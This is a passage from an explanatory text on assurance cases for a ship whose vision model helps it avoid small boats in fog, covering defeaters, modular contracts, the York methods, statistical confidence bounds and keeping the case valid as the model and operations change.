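| Element | What it gives the argument | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The context and operating conditions | Coastal waters, visibility of 0.5 to 2 nautical miles, drifting boats, ferries |
| Structure | Responsibilities, and so the subject of each smaller claim | The model reports, the officer confirms, the navigation system turns |
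| Mechanisms | Warrants | Why a result from the trials should hold next winter |
| Composition | The items that the evidence must cover | The sharpening software, weights and threshold of version 4 |

Knowledge of the mechanisms makes the most difference. An engineer who has timed 20 turns at 10 knots can predict the next one because she knows how water acts on a rudder and what would change the result, such as a heavier cargo. She therefore needs only a fairly small number of trials to support the claim about turning. Nobody knows as much about how the vision model finds boats, so the company has to rely on the weaker warrant that the future will resemble the sample. It therefore needs many more tests and also has to show that it chose the right boats.

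Composition guards against a simpler mistake. The company mustn't accept results from tests that used different sharpening software.

Wei and colleagues point out that GSN and CAE diagrams don't provide proper links to the engineering models behind them. An author can type "see control structure" in a box, but software can't follow the reference. Wei's team built a tool that makes such links and tried it on an underwater vehicle. For one ship, a spreadsheet that matches claims to parts would be enough if somebody maintains it.

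### The fog argument

The outline below shows the company's case. C marks a claim and D marks a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. All the numbers are illustrative.

- C0: The ship collides or runs aground no more than once in 100,000 hours.
  - Context: Norwegian coastal waters, at most 10 knots, visibility of 0.5 to 2 nautical miles, version 4 of the vision model, a qualified officer on watch, the next 12 months.
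  - Warrant: the accident rate is how often a boat lies dead ahead and doesn't move away (C5), times the share of those boats that the ship fails to clear (C1), plus all other accidents (C6).
  - C1, the interaction: model, officer and navigation system together bring the ship clear of such a boat within 180 seconds in at least 97 of 100 approaches. Evidence: trials with a drifting boat, not yet done.
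    - C2, the model: it reports a boat by half a nautical mile in at least 99 of 100 approaches. Evidence: 992 of 1,000 tests.
      - D1: it missed eight of the 20 drifting boats in those tests. Open.
    - C3, the officer: responds correctly to a proposed turn within 60 seconds in at least 99 of 100 cases. Evidence: bridge simulator.
      - D2: the officers knew that somebody was watching them. Open.
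    - C4, the navigation system: brings the ship clear within 90 seconds of confirmation in at least 999 of 1,000 cases. Evidence: turning trials at 10 knots.
    - D3: reports flicker in mist, so the officer waits and the turn starts late. Open.
  - C5: The ship meets such a boat no more than once in 4,000 hours. Evidence: coastal radar records.
    - D4: radar often misses small boats, so the real figure may be higher. Open.
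  - C6: Other accidents happen no more than 0.25 times in 100,000 hours. Undeveloped.

The arithmetic at the top of the case is correct. C1 and C5 together allow 0.75 collisions in 100,000 hours, and C6 brings the total to one. But the case doesn't yet support C0. By writing the case down, the company has learned that it needs to deal with the drifting boats before it spends more on the rudder.

### Why good parts don't prove the top claim

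The ship can hit the boat even if C2, C3 and C4, each about a different part of the system, are all true. This happened in the late-turn scenario, where a flickering report came back as a new object. The model reported the boat on time and the officer answered the second proposal within the limit, but the ship came clear 10 seconds too late.

If this happened in five of every 100 approaches, the ship would fail in about seven, counting the ordinary failures of each part. That would mean 1.75 collisions per 100,000 hours, which exceeds the limit of one for all accidents.

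C3 also covers only the turns that the navigation system proposes. An officer could answer every proposal correctly and still never look up while the screen is empty, which is when the officer most needs to watch for boats the system has missed.

The company should add claims to the argument that reports stay steady and that officers keep looking out, but these cover only the interactions that somebody has already found. C1 therefore needs its own evidence, from trials of the whole ship with an officer on the bridge.

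### Modules and contracts

No single team can write the whole assurance case, because the supplier knows the network, the shipyard knows the rudder, and the company knows its officers. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that a manufacturer build its case from its suppliers' cases. This requires the parties to agree on what each relies on from the others.

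Hafver's "assurance contracts" serve that purpose, and McGeorge and Glomsrud describe how they can work. Each contract pairs assumptions with a guarantee. The supplier's experts argue that the component delivers its guarantee whenever the assumptions hold. Somebody else argues, in a separate module, that each assumption follows from what another party guarantees. If the company replaces a component, it can keep every module whose assumptions haven't changed.

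Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, give a template with six fields. Filled in for the vision model, with invented entries, it might read:

| Field | Vision model, version 4 |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Tell the navigation system what lies around the ship |
| Function | Find objects in images and estimate where they are |
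| Input | Images from four cameras |
| Assumption | Clean lenses; visibility of at least half a nautical mile; boats at least four metres long and under way |
| Output | A bearing, a range and a confidence score for each object |
| Guarantee | Reports at least 99 of 100 such boats by half a nautical mile |

The navigation system's contract assumes that the system will receive reports of boats whether or not they are moving. The supplier guarantees reports only of boats under way, so the guarantee does not satisfy the assumption. The company can discover this by comparing the two on paper.

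Contracts can also fail when the two sides mean different things by the same words, and Rushby doubts that GSN's features for modular cases prevent this. Suppose the supplier counts a boat as "reported" when the network detects it, but the company counts it when a mark appears on the screen. A boat detected below the alarm threshold would then count as reported for the supplier but not for the company.

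McGeorge and Glomsrud hold that, once experts have verified every component and every link between contracts, the theory gives enough reason for confidence in the system's guarantee. They demonstrate this on an abstract system of three components. They also accept that the theory gives no insight into how a system behaves, and they leave experts to verify that the contracts are complete. On the ship, every contract could be in order even if none covered flickering reports. A contract is a good place to record an interaction, but an analyst has to find the interaction first, for example with STPA.

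### What a supplier can promise about a learned component

A hydraulics firm can promise that its rudder will reach any commanded angle within ten seconds, as long as the oil pressure stays above a stated level. The crew can read the pressure on a gauge, and one slow movement while the pressure is above that level shows that the firm has broken its promise.

The vision model's supplier can promise a miss rate, but it can't honestly promise that the model will report every boat. The rate holds only for a particular mix of boats and weather, so the assumptions have to state that mix as well as the limits. An officer can't tell whether the next boat comes from the right mix, and one missed boat doesn't show that the model has failed to meet the promised rate. The company may need data from hundreds of approaches to find that out. It also can't multiply the model's miss rate by the officer's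 to estimate how often both will miss a boat, because they tend to miss the same ones.

Some promises can be firm, mostly because they concern the ordinary software around the network or the conduct of the supplier:

- A report reaches the navigation system within half a second of the image.
- A reported object stays on the screen for at least ten seconds after the model loses it.
- The supplier changes no part of version 4 without notice.
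- The supplier passes on any failure that another customer reports.

The ten-second rule would deal with the flicker in the scenario if the software also treated the returning boat as the same object. The rule is more useful to the company than a slightly better detection rate.

Glomsrud and colleagues add the rule that whichever component makes the decisions takes responsibility for the whole, so it must allow for the limited accuracy of the reports it receives. On this ship the officer and the navigation system share the decision, and the company has to give them enough time and sea room to cope with the boats the model misses.

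Evidence for a component can be observations of its behaviour, insight into how it works inside, or circumstantial evidence about the competence of the people who made it. A company that buys a vision model has its own observations and perhaps an audit of the supplier, but very little insight into how the model works. A certificate of good management shouldn't be accepted as a substitute for that insight.

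### York's methods for joining the levels

Researchers at the University of York have published three linked methods that give more detailed guidance. One is *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues set out in 2021. The engineer starts with the safety requirements already set for the learned component as part of the wider system, then works through six stages that each produce part of the argument: setting the scope, deriving the model's requirements from the system's, managing data, training, verification and deployment.

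AMLAS connects the system and component levels near the start of the process and again at the end. Near the start, the team turns the system requirement "the ship must clear a drifting boat" into the model requirement "the model must report drifting boats by half a nautical mile in these conditions", which determines what data the team needs. At the end, the team tests the model inside the system to check that it still meets the original safety requirement. The method depends on the component having been given the right requirement. A team given the requirement "report 99 of 100 boats" could follow all six stages and still have a model that misses the drifting ones.

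Hawkins and other colleagues addressed this in 2022 with *Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments* (SACE). The method starts with the operating context and hazardous scenarios, defines how the system is to operate safely, and carries the resulting requirements through the design to the components. Teams can then use AMLAS for the learned components. One of the eight stages covers what happens when the system leaves its intended context, which for the ship means entering mist thicker than the claim allows. SACE is meant for systems that make their own decisions, so the shipping company would have to give more attention to the officer than the method requires.

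*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, puts these methods into a larger case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument starts from the whole system and its social setting, and covers both narrow components and general-purpose models. For general-purpose models, it emphasises hazards that come from the model's advanced capabilities, which a list of requirements for one task would not cover.

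The ethical part draws on earlier York work. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) propose a top claim that no affected group could reasonably object to the system's use. The claims below it cover benefit, unjustified harm, human autonomy and the fair distribution of all three, with transparency in a supporting role. The paper illustrates the pattern with a hypothetical robot taxi. The people in the drifting boat bear a risk from the vision model and gain nothing from it, so a low accident rate alone wouldn't establish the claim about fairness. The pattern helps a team ask the right people but doesn't specify how much risk is fair.

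### A template and a government tender

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and finds three common weaknesses. Authors often claim that a system is no worse than a baseline without saying whether anyone has assured the baseline. Many don't state what makes their evidence good enough. And no more than a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring after deployment.

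Lee and colleagues respond with lists of claim, argument and evidence types, and four patterns that combine them. The patterns cover hazards that emerge only in testing, systems with no known right answers, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on thresholds. A company can use the lists to notice, for example, that all its evidence comes from tests and none from operation.

Lee and colleagues try out the pattern for systems with no known right answers on a pilot for a government that evaluates tenders. Normally two people score each bid independently. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaces one of them, working from the bid and the scoring rules. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so they claim only that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8%. They set a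 threshold of 5% and conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. If the rates count tenders, the gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender in 200, which is far too small to show an improvement. Lee and colleagues also compare the wrong number with their limit. They use the 2.8% itself, but to show that the new process is no worse, they would need to use the difference between the two rates. Even then, a limit of five percentage points would be too loose, because it would allow an AI to raise inconsistency from 3% to nearly 8%.

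Agreement between the AI and the human also doesn't show that their choices are accurate. If both favour well-written bids from weak suppliers, they will agree with each other and choose badly. Similarly, two officers who both overlook grey hulls are consistent with each other but wrong. The template didn't prevent the fault in this example, but setting the argument out in parts lets a reader find the faulty step in a few minutes.

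### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, whose work underlies STPA, raised a deeper objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification. She argued that confirmation bias will lead people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is *unsafe*.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and that most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

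The shipping company could easily do the same on a smaller scale. A team that had to support C2 would accept 992 successes in 1,000, while one that had to attack it would sort the eight failures by type of boat and find that all eight involved drifting boats.

Defenders of assurance cases mostly accept the danger. Haugen writes that we can also gain confidence in a claim by looking hard for reasons to think it false and finding none. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British network of safety engineers, tells authors to seek counter-evidence. It also warns that claims written before their evidence exists can become self-fulfilling prophecies. C1 carries this risk because the company has not yet run the trials with a drifting boat and could choose a calm, bright day for them.

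Some methods make the search for doubts part of the case. In Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and Rushby developed from CAE, authors record doubts, called defeaters, beside the claims they threaten and leave them there with their answers so that reviewers can see both. The case is good enough when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Eliminative argumentation, from John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further by holding that confidence comes only from removing reasons for doubt. It distinguishes doubts about claims, evidence and inferences. D3 is a doubt about an inference, because each part can do its job and the conclusion can still be false.

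The same biased authors choose the defeaters, so they may list ten that they can answer and omit the one they can't. It helps to take the list from somewhere else. Every STPA loss scenario for the ship is a possible defeater, and so is every "still unknown" entry in the CESM table. The company then has to answer the loss scenarios found with Leveson's own method before it can claim success.

### Does looking for defeaters work?

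*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases of any kind are effective, and that such evidence is hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but people who write safety cases for a living aren't neutral judges. In 2005, the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case might also have said that safety cases were effective.

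A 1984 psychology experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston offers some indirect support. They asked students to assess research on the death penalty. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias. Telling them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction made them noticeably less biased. This favours a method that makes authors write down specific doubts over one that only asks them to be objective. But the students did not stand to lose a contract, and they did not have to work out for themselves how a ship might fail.

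The RobotCorp exercise is closer to real practice. Its team found unresolved defeaters and other mismatches in a supplier's safety case, and abandoned the fictional company's first plan. Written doubts can therefore change a decision, at least when no real money is at stake, but the exercise doesn't show whether they prevent accidents.

Once the shipping company's team believes its list of defeaters is complete, the company can test the list by giving the case to two outsiders, one of them a watch officer from another firm, and paying them for each serious doubt the team missed. If they find several in a day, the list was poor, and the company should hold back the case until the team has searched again.

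## Judging whether the evidence justifies confidence

If an assessor accepts a false claim in the shipping company's case, the ship that sails will be more dangerous than people think. Rejecting a true claim also does harm, because in the invented figures ships without the vision model have twice the accident rate. Haugen calls the risk of either mistake assurance risk and distinguishes it from system risk, the risk that the ship causes a loss. Slowing the ship down reduces system risk but not assurance risk, which only better knowledge can reduce.

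How confident does the assessor need to be? Haugen points out that people have no universal threshold for accepting a claim. For a particular decision, though, an assessor can work one out with a formula from Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

The expected accident rate is PR₁ + (1 − P)R₂, where P is the assessor's confidence that the argument is right, R₁ is the accident rate if it is right, and R₂ is the expected rate if it is wrong. Suppose the ship has one accident in 100,000 hours if the argument is right, and ten if it is wrong because the model relies on wakes. The expected rate is then 1.45 at 95% confidence and 2.8 at 80%. Similar ships without the model have two accidents in 100,000 hours, so the assessor needs to be at least 89% confident to expect the model to make the ship safer. R₂ is hard to estimate,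 but the calculation shows that an argument that is probably right may still not justify using the model.

### How objective the evidence is

Haugen judges the strength of knowledge by its objectivity, and draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas for what that means. An assessor looks at how people produced the evidence, how they reasoned about it and how experts came to agree on it. For the fog case, the difference between weak and strong evidence might look like this:

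| What the assessor examines | Weak | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the evidence | The supplier picks the test images and decides by eye whether the model found each boat | A test boat records its own position, and the company fixes the routes and the pass mark beforehand |
| Reasoning about it | The manager who bought the model explains the eight missed boats | Somebody with no stake in the purchase explains them |
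| Agreeing on it | Three vision engineers from one firm approve the method | A vision engineer, a watch officer and a statistician debate it and record where they still differ |

Haugen thinks agreement among experts counts for more when they have different but relevant skills. Three vision engineers could easily agree on a test that any watch officer would call unrealistic.

Haugen also separates the intensity of verification from its rigour. Intensity is how many parts, documents and stages of the ship's life the testers cover, and rigour is how thoroughly and formally they examine each one. He compares verification to a mesh, in which more intensity makes the openings smaller and more rigour means inspecting each opening more closely. Testing a thousand approaches to ferries and marking each only "seen" or "missed" is intense but not rigorous. Testing twenty approaches to a drifting boat,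 with an engineer checking every image, is the reverse. An assessor who asks only for "more testing" will probably get more ferry approaches, checked no more closely than before.

Haugen rejects any checklist that adds up marks for these qualities. He argues that strength of knowledge is itself emergent, so experts have to judge it for each project as a whole. In the ship example, a test could score well on independence, record-keeping and expert agreement but be worthless because the testers used the wrong version of the sharpening software.

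Haugen warns assessors not to rely on what seems reasonable to them, because that depends on their existing beliefs. But experts who have such beliefs still make the final judgement, and Haugen doesn't resolve this difficulty.

### Whether two assessors would agree

An assessor who uses these criteria knows what to examine, but not how much independence or agreement is enough. Two assessors could therefore apply the criteria properly and still disagree. A former ship's master might reject the simulator results because the officers knew they were being watched, while a software engineer might accept them because the instructors recorded everything carefully.

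Direct studies of agreement between assessors of assurance cases seem to be rare. The closest evidence comes from Kitchenham, Sjoberg and colleagues (2010), who asked eight reviewers to judge four papers on software engineering experiments with a nine-question checklist. Reviewers agreed poorly when they worked alone and much better when they worked together. Two pairs who discussed the papers were more consistent than eight people working separately. But four papers is a small sample, and a pair can also reach agreement because one person gives way. Still, if reviewers working alone agreed poorly with a specific checklist, assessors using Haugen's broader criteria are unlikely to agree better without discussion.

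One practitioner interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) said the best way to gain qualitative confidence was a big open discussion between a case's authors and several reviewers. Twelve of the 19 interviewees had used defeaters, which are specific doubts about the argument or evidence, to challenge a case. They generally found this valuable but didn't always know when to stop looking for more. A case full of answered doubts can also seem stronger than it is.

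Rushby has a similar objection to "Baconian probability", which is the number of doubts resolved divided by the number considered. Suppose the company has resolved four of eight doubts about the ship's case, for a score of 50%. It could add 12 trivial doubts, resolve them all and raise the score to 80% without learning anything about the ship.

Reviewers also face more ordinary obstacles. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), they often have to piece the argument together from scattered documents, and the people who wrote the case may assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do. Software can check a case's structure, for example whether every claim leads to evidence. But *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that such tools offer limited help with content, and that language models used to find defeaters have limited coverage and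 still depend on human judgement. In the ship example, a tool could detect that the claim about other accidents has no evidence, but it would be much less likely to detect that nearly all the test boats were moving.

A sensible arrangement is to have two assessors with different backgrounds each write down a judgement on every claim before they talk, because nobody can tell afterwards how far apart they were at first. They then discuss their differences and record what changed either assessor's mind. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends keeping a similar record of each doubt, including the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. The reason matters most when somebody dismisses a doubt, since a later reviewer may want to check the dismissal.

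### What a clean record supports

Assessors have less room to disagree about evidence they can count. If the ship makes 300 passages through fog without breaking its minimum safe distance, its failure rate could still be above zero. A ship that failed in 1% of passages would have a roughly 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of the same clean record. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate because any higher rate would make the record less than 5% likely.

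For *n* clean trials, the bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If each passage takes two hours, the company's ten ships, at a combined 4,000 hours a year, would need 15 years to make 30,000 passages. Supporting the top claim in this way would take them 75 years without an accident.

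Failures increase the number of trials needed. The company wants the whole ship to clear a boat in at least 97 of 100 approaches. About 100 approaches without a failure would support that, but with one failure the company would need nearly 160. Failures also weaken the vision model's result of 992 in 1,000. The model missed 0.8% of boats, which is under the limit of 1%, but the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1.4%. So even if all the boats had been alike, the test wouldn't have shown at the 95% level that the model meets the limit.

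### When the trials count for less

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent and represent the conditions in the claim, and the system stays the same throughout. Each of these requirements is hard to meet at sea.

Suppose the company made its 300 passages on 30 foggy days, ten a day. The fog, the light and the officer changed little during a day, so a success in the morning made success in the afternoon likely. In the extreme case, each day counts as a single trial, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. The right figure lies between these two. The company would learn more from passages on another foggy day than from extra passages on the same day.

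Most of those passages may also have been easy. If a boat lay dead ahead in only six of them, the company has evidence from only six successful approaches, and the upper bound on the probability of failing to clear such a boat is 39%.

People can also select trials without meaning to cheat. A master who postpones a passage when the fog looks bad removes the hardest cases. An engineer who discards one failure because a lens was dirty lowers the bound from 1.6% to 1%, although lenses get dirty on ordinary voyages too. Selection between products is harder to detect. If a supplier tried 20 versions of a model that each failed in 1% of passages, the chance that at least one completed 300 passages without failure would be 63%. The assessor should therefore ask for a list of every trial that anyone planned, including trials that the company cancelled or discarded and trials of rejected versions.

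Evidence gathered on one version of the model may not apply to the next. If the supplier changed the model twice during the 300 passages, each of the three versions may have been used on only 100, which gives a bound of 3%. The company can combine the records only if it can show that the changes made no difference to what the model detects. The officers' behaviour can change too, and by the last passage they may be looking out of the window less than they did on the first.

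### What earlier knowledge adds

A 95% upper bound of 1% does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian methods, which start with a belief held before the trials and update it with the results. People may choose a starting belief that suits them. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this risk by requiring only one modest belief and using worst-case assumptions for everything else.

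Rushby describes how this works for aircraft software. The assessor states a confidence *p* that the software has no faults at all. The probability that it survives *n* flights is then:

S(n) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Here *q* is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses the value that gives the worst prediction after the clean flights so far. For example, if *p* is 90% and the software has had 300 clean flights, the probability that the next 300 will also be clean is at least 97%, and the probability that the next 2,700 will be clean is at least 93%.

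Rushby uses the method to explain why regulators can reasonably approve an aircraft after perhaps a thousand test flights, even though aircraft of that type may go on to make a hundred million flights. The test flights need to justify confidence only in the first six months of service, with a small fleet. Experience from those months then helps justify confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. The shipping company could expand in the same way, starting with one ship.

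The method doesn't fit the vision model directly, because the model is known to miss some boats, so *p* is zero and the worst-case prediction is useless. The method better suits the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that keeps a reported boat on the screen.

For the whole ship, the assessor can adapt the idea by starting from a weaker belief. Suppose she is 70% confident, before the trials, that the ship fails in no more than one passage in 1,000. In the worst case, the other 30% of her belief lies just above a failure rate of 1%. After 300 clean passages, her confidence that the rate is no more than 1% is at least:

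0.7 × 0.999³⁰⁰ ÷ (0.7 × 0.999³⁰⁰ + 0.3 × 0.99³⁰⁰) ≈ 97%

A colleague who started at 20% would reach only 79% with the same data. The two should compare their reasons for their starting figures, and those reasons have to come from the assurance case. Neither result is valid unless the passages were independent and representative.

### Combining confidence

The ship will clear a boat in time only if five smaller claims are all true: the model reports the boat, its reports stay steady, the officer responds to the proposed turn, officers keep looking out, and the navigation system completes the turn. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in each claim. If the claims are independent, her confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they aren't, it can't be lower than 75%, because the probability that at least one claim is false is at most 5 × 5%, or 25%.

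Both figures leave out whether the five claims are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a separate condition, called a sideclaim, and multiply by the confidence in it. If the assessor is only 60% confident that nobody has overlooked another interaction, the 77% falls to 46%. Better evidence that raised confidence in each of the five claims to 99% would increase the result only to 57%. Raising confidence in the sideclaim to 90% instead would increase it to 70%.

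When behaviour is emergent, the sideclaim is usually the weakest part, which is another reason to run trials of the whole ship. A failure that none of the five claims covers would show that the list was incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidence, or adding doubts, throughout a case. They no longer do so in general, because the result shrinks at every level of the argument and takes little account of how the argument works. The assessor should first ask why a claim has several others beneath it. The table applies some of their figures to the ship:

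| Why there are several claims | How to combine them | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true | Multiply the confidences | Five claims at 95% | 77% |
| Each supports the same conclusion by a different method | Multiply the doubts | Trials at 95%, simulation at 90% | 99.5% |
| Each covers different conditions | Average them, weighted by share of the risk | Day 90% (with 60% of the risk), dusk 95% (30%), night 80% (10%) | 90.5% |

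The 99.5% is the least trustworthy figure because it holds only if the trials and the simulation have unrelated weaknesses. If both left out drifting boats, the simulation might add nothing to the 95% from the trials.

### Numbers and judgement

Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, doubt that such calculations should be used in safety decisions. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* examined 12 methods. Most of the methods' inventors had offered only a worked example with a plausible answer, and only two had assessed their methods empirically. Graydon and Holloway found cases in which nine of the methods gave implausible results. With one method, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%.

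Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method would give 0.009% in that example. They also would not have reached the calculation, because they check the logic and the defeaters first and calculate only for arguments that pass. Graydon and Holloway had also shown that averaging can hide one very weak claim among 19 strong ones, but the same reply applies, since a reviewer should already have rejected the weak claim. This defence is fair, but it means that the assessment relies mostly on people's judgement, and the calculation comes afterwards. It also does not meet the demand for evidence that assessors make better decisions with the numbers than without them.

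Both verbal and numerical expressions of confidence can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people understood "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, which contributed to its failure. They contrast this with the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on precise risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about its seals in the cold. DNV's *Guidelines on demonstrating safety of novel subsea technologies* give judgement some support by stating that quantitative reliability doesn't adequately represent safety in complex systems.

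For the ship, numbers are most useful for finding which doubts could change the assessor's decision. She can test this by changing each figure in turn. If she would refuse the case with 60% confidence in the sideclaim and accept it with 90%, the company knows to spend its money on evidence for the sideclaim. Using the final percentage as a pass mark is much riskier, because the company can adjust a dozen subjective inputs until the case passes.

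### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A good safety case is also of little use if the person who signs it doesn't understand it. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed making that understanding something an assessor can examine. They argue that a well-written safety case no longer shows that its writers understood the system, because companies are in a hurry and AI can produce documents that seem coherent but that nobody has understood.

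The Understanding Basis, one of the proposal's two documents, extends the assurance case to explain why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It covers whether the argument holds together and fits with knowledge from elsewhere, how evidence supports it, and whether its simplifications are true enough for the purpose. On the ship, a single detection range of half a nautical mile is true enough for calculating the time available to turn, but not for estimating how often the model misses drifting boats.

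In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand well enough the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each, the decision-maker should be able to reason about it, explain it, predict what a change would do, challenge it, and say how it would need to be revised. The decision-maker doesn't have to master every detail. For example, the operations director may rely on an engineer's understanding of the rudder, but has to say so and justify relying on it.

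An assessor could test the director's understanding by asking what would happen if the ship sailed at 12 knots instead of 10. The ship would cover half a nautical mile in 150 seconds instead of 180. The officer and the navigation system may need all of that time, so the 30-second margin would disappear. Someone who has read only the summary probably couldn't work that out.

Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all four subjects but haven't tried them on decision-makers, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. A director could also rehearse the answers. Their RobotCorp exercise gave one encouraging sign, because writing the statements made team members admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had built the case themselves.

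The statement lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on each item. The operations director might not know how the sharpening software works, which is acceptable if every test used the same version. The director doesn't know why the vision model missed eight of the 20 drifting boats. The decision depends on that, so the ship shouldn't sail in fog with the model until somebody finds out why or adds protection that doesn't rely on the model.

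## Keeping the case valid as models, people and surroundings change

Suppose the shipping company deals with the drifting boats and an assessor accepts its case. The claim covers 12 months of operation in Norwegian coastal waters with version 4 of the vision model and a qualified officer. During that year the supplier may release version 5, the officers will form new habits, and a new timetable may send the ship to another port. Any of these changes can make the claim false even if nobody edits the case.

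### Changes in each CESM element

The company can sort changes by CESM element, because each element supports a different part of the case.

| Element | Example of a change | What it puts in doubt | How the company finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | The supplier releases version 5, or the crew fits a new type of camera | Tests of the vision model and of the whole ship | Release notes and maintenance records |
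| Structure | The watch officer must also monitor the engines | Response times and look-out | The company's own orders |
| Environment | The ship starts calling at a port with many rowing boats | The mix of boats in the tests, and how often one lies dead ahead | Voyage plans and coastal radar |
| Mechanisms | Officers look out less because the model is usually right | The joint failure rate | Only by measuring again |

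Changes in mechanisms are the hardest to notice because nobody orders them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes one kind, practical drift, in which people relax a safeguard slightly to get more work done, no accident follows, and the relaxed practice becomes normal.

Their example, with illustrative figures, is an aircraft that taxis by itself and uses a neural network to estimate its position on the runway. A safeguard switches the network off if the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. The safeguard works in 24 of 32 tests (75%). Operators then let the aircraft stray further, to clear the runway sooner, and by the original standard the safeguard fails in four of the next ten operations. Overall, it has now worked 30 times in 42 (71%). The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which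 is still in the same risk category. When operators also delay the emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000. This is 15 times the starting figure and above the approved limit, although no aircraft has left the runway.

Denney and Pai keep counting failures against the original standard after operators relax it. Likewise, if the shipping company cuts its minimum safe distance from 300 metres to 200, it should keep counting passes within 300 metres.

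Their arithmetic also shows how old data can hide a change. They expected something to obscure the runway markings in one operation in 20, and weighted that expectation as if it came from 200 past observations. Something obscured the markings in four of the ten new operations. If the rate were still one in 20, the chance of that would be about one in 1,000, yet the combined estimate rises only from 5% to 6.7%. An analyst should ask whether the old data still apply before averaging them with the new.

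*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a method that gives recent data more influence by using a moving window of observations. The method cuts confidence promptly after a violation, but this means departing from exact Bayesian updating. Herd and Heinemann demonstrated it in simulation on a driving function that detects traffic cones.

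### When a model changes what it will meet

A model can also change its surroundings. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment. The worry is older than machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it predicted.

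Suppose a coastal authority publishes a model's forecast of how many small boats will use a narrow channel each afternoon. Without a forecast, 30 would come. Some owners stay away when they expect a crowd, so the number that comes is:

boats = 30 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 30 therefore brings only 15 boats. If the developers retrain the model on that result, it forecasts 15, and an average of 22.5 come. The next forecast, of 22.5, brings 18.75. With more retraining the forecast settles at 20, the only number that is still correct after people have heard it. If each extra boat in the forecast kept more than one boat away, the error would grow with each retraining.

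*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible in such situations but shows that they are often undesirable. In the channel, an accurate forecast of 20 boats results in 20 boats, while a wrong forecast of 30 results in only 15, which is safer.

The ship acts on the vision model's reports, and people notice how it behaves. Suppose local fishermen learn that it always turns for them and stop moving out of its way. The ship now meets a boat dead ahead every 3,000 hours instead of every 4,000. If it still fails to avoid three in 100 of these boats, collisions with them rise from 0.75 to 1 per 100,000 hours, which uses up the company's whole allowance for accidents.

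The model also affects the images used to train later versions, a cycle that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes in general terms. The ship turns away from boats that the model reports, so its close-range images increasingly show boats that the model missed. If the supplier labels new images with the model's reports, it trains the next version to miss those boats too.

### AssuranceOps

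DNV proposes AssuranceOps as a way to keep up with change. It builds on machine learning operations (MLOps), the largely automated routines engineers use to train, release and monitor models. An MLOps pipeline can show that a new model version passed its tests, but a team also needs to know whether the assurance case's claim about the ship still holds.

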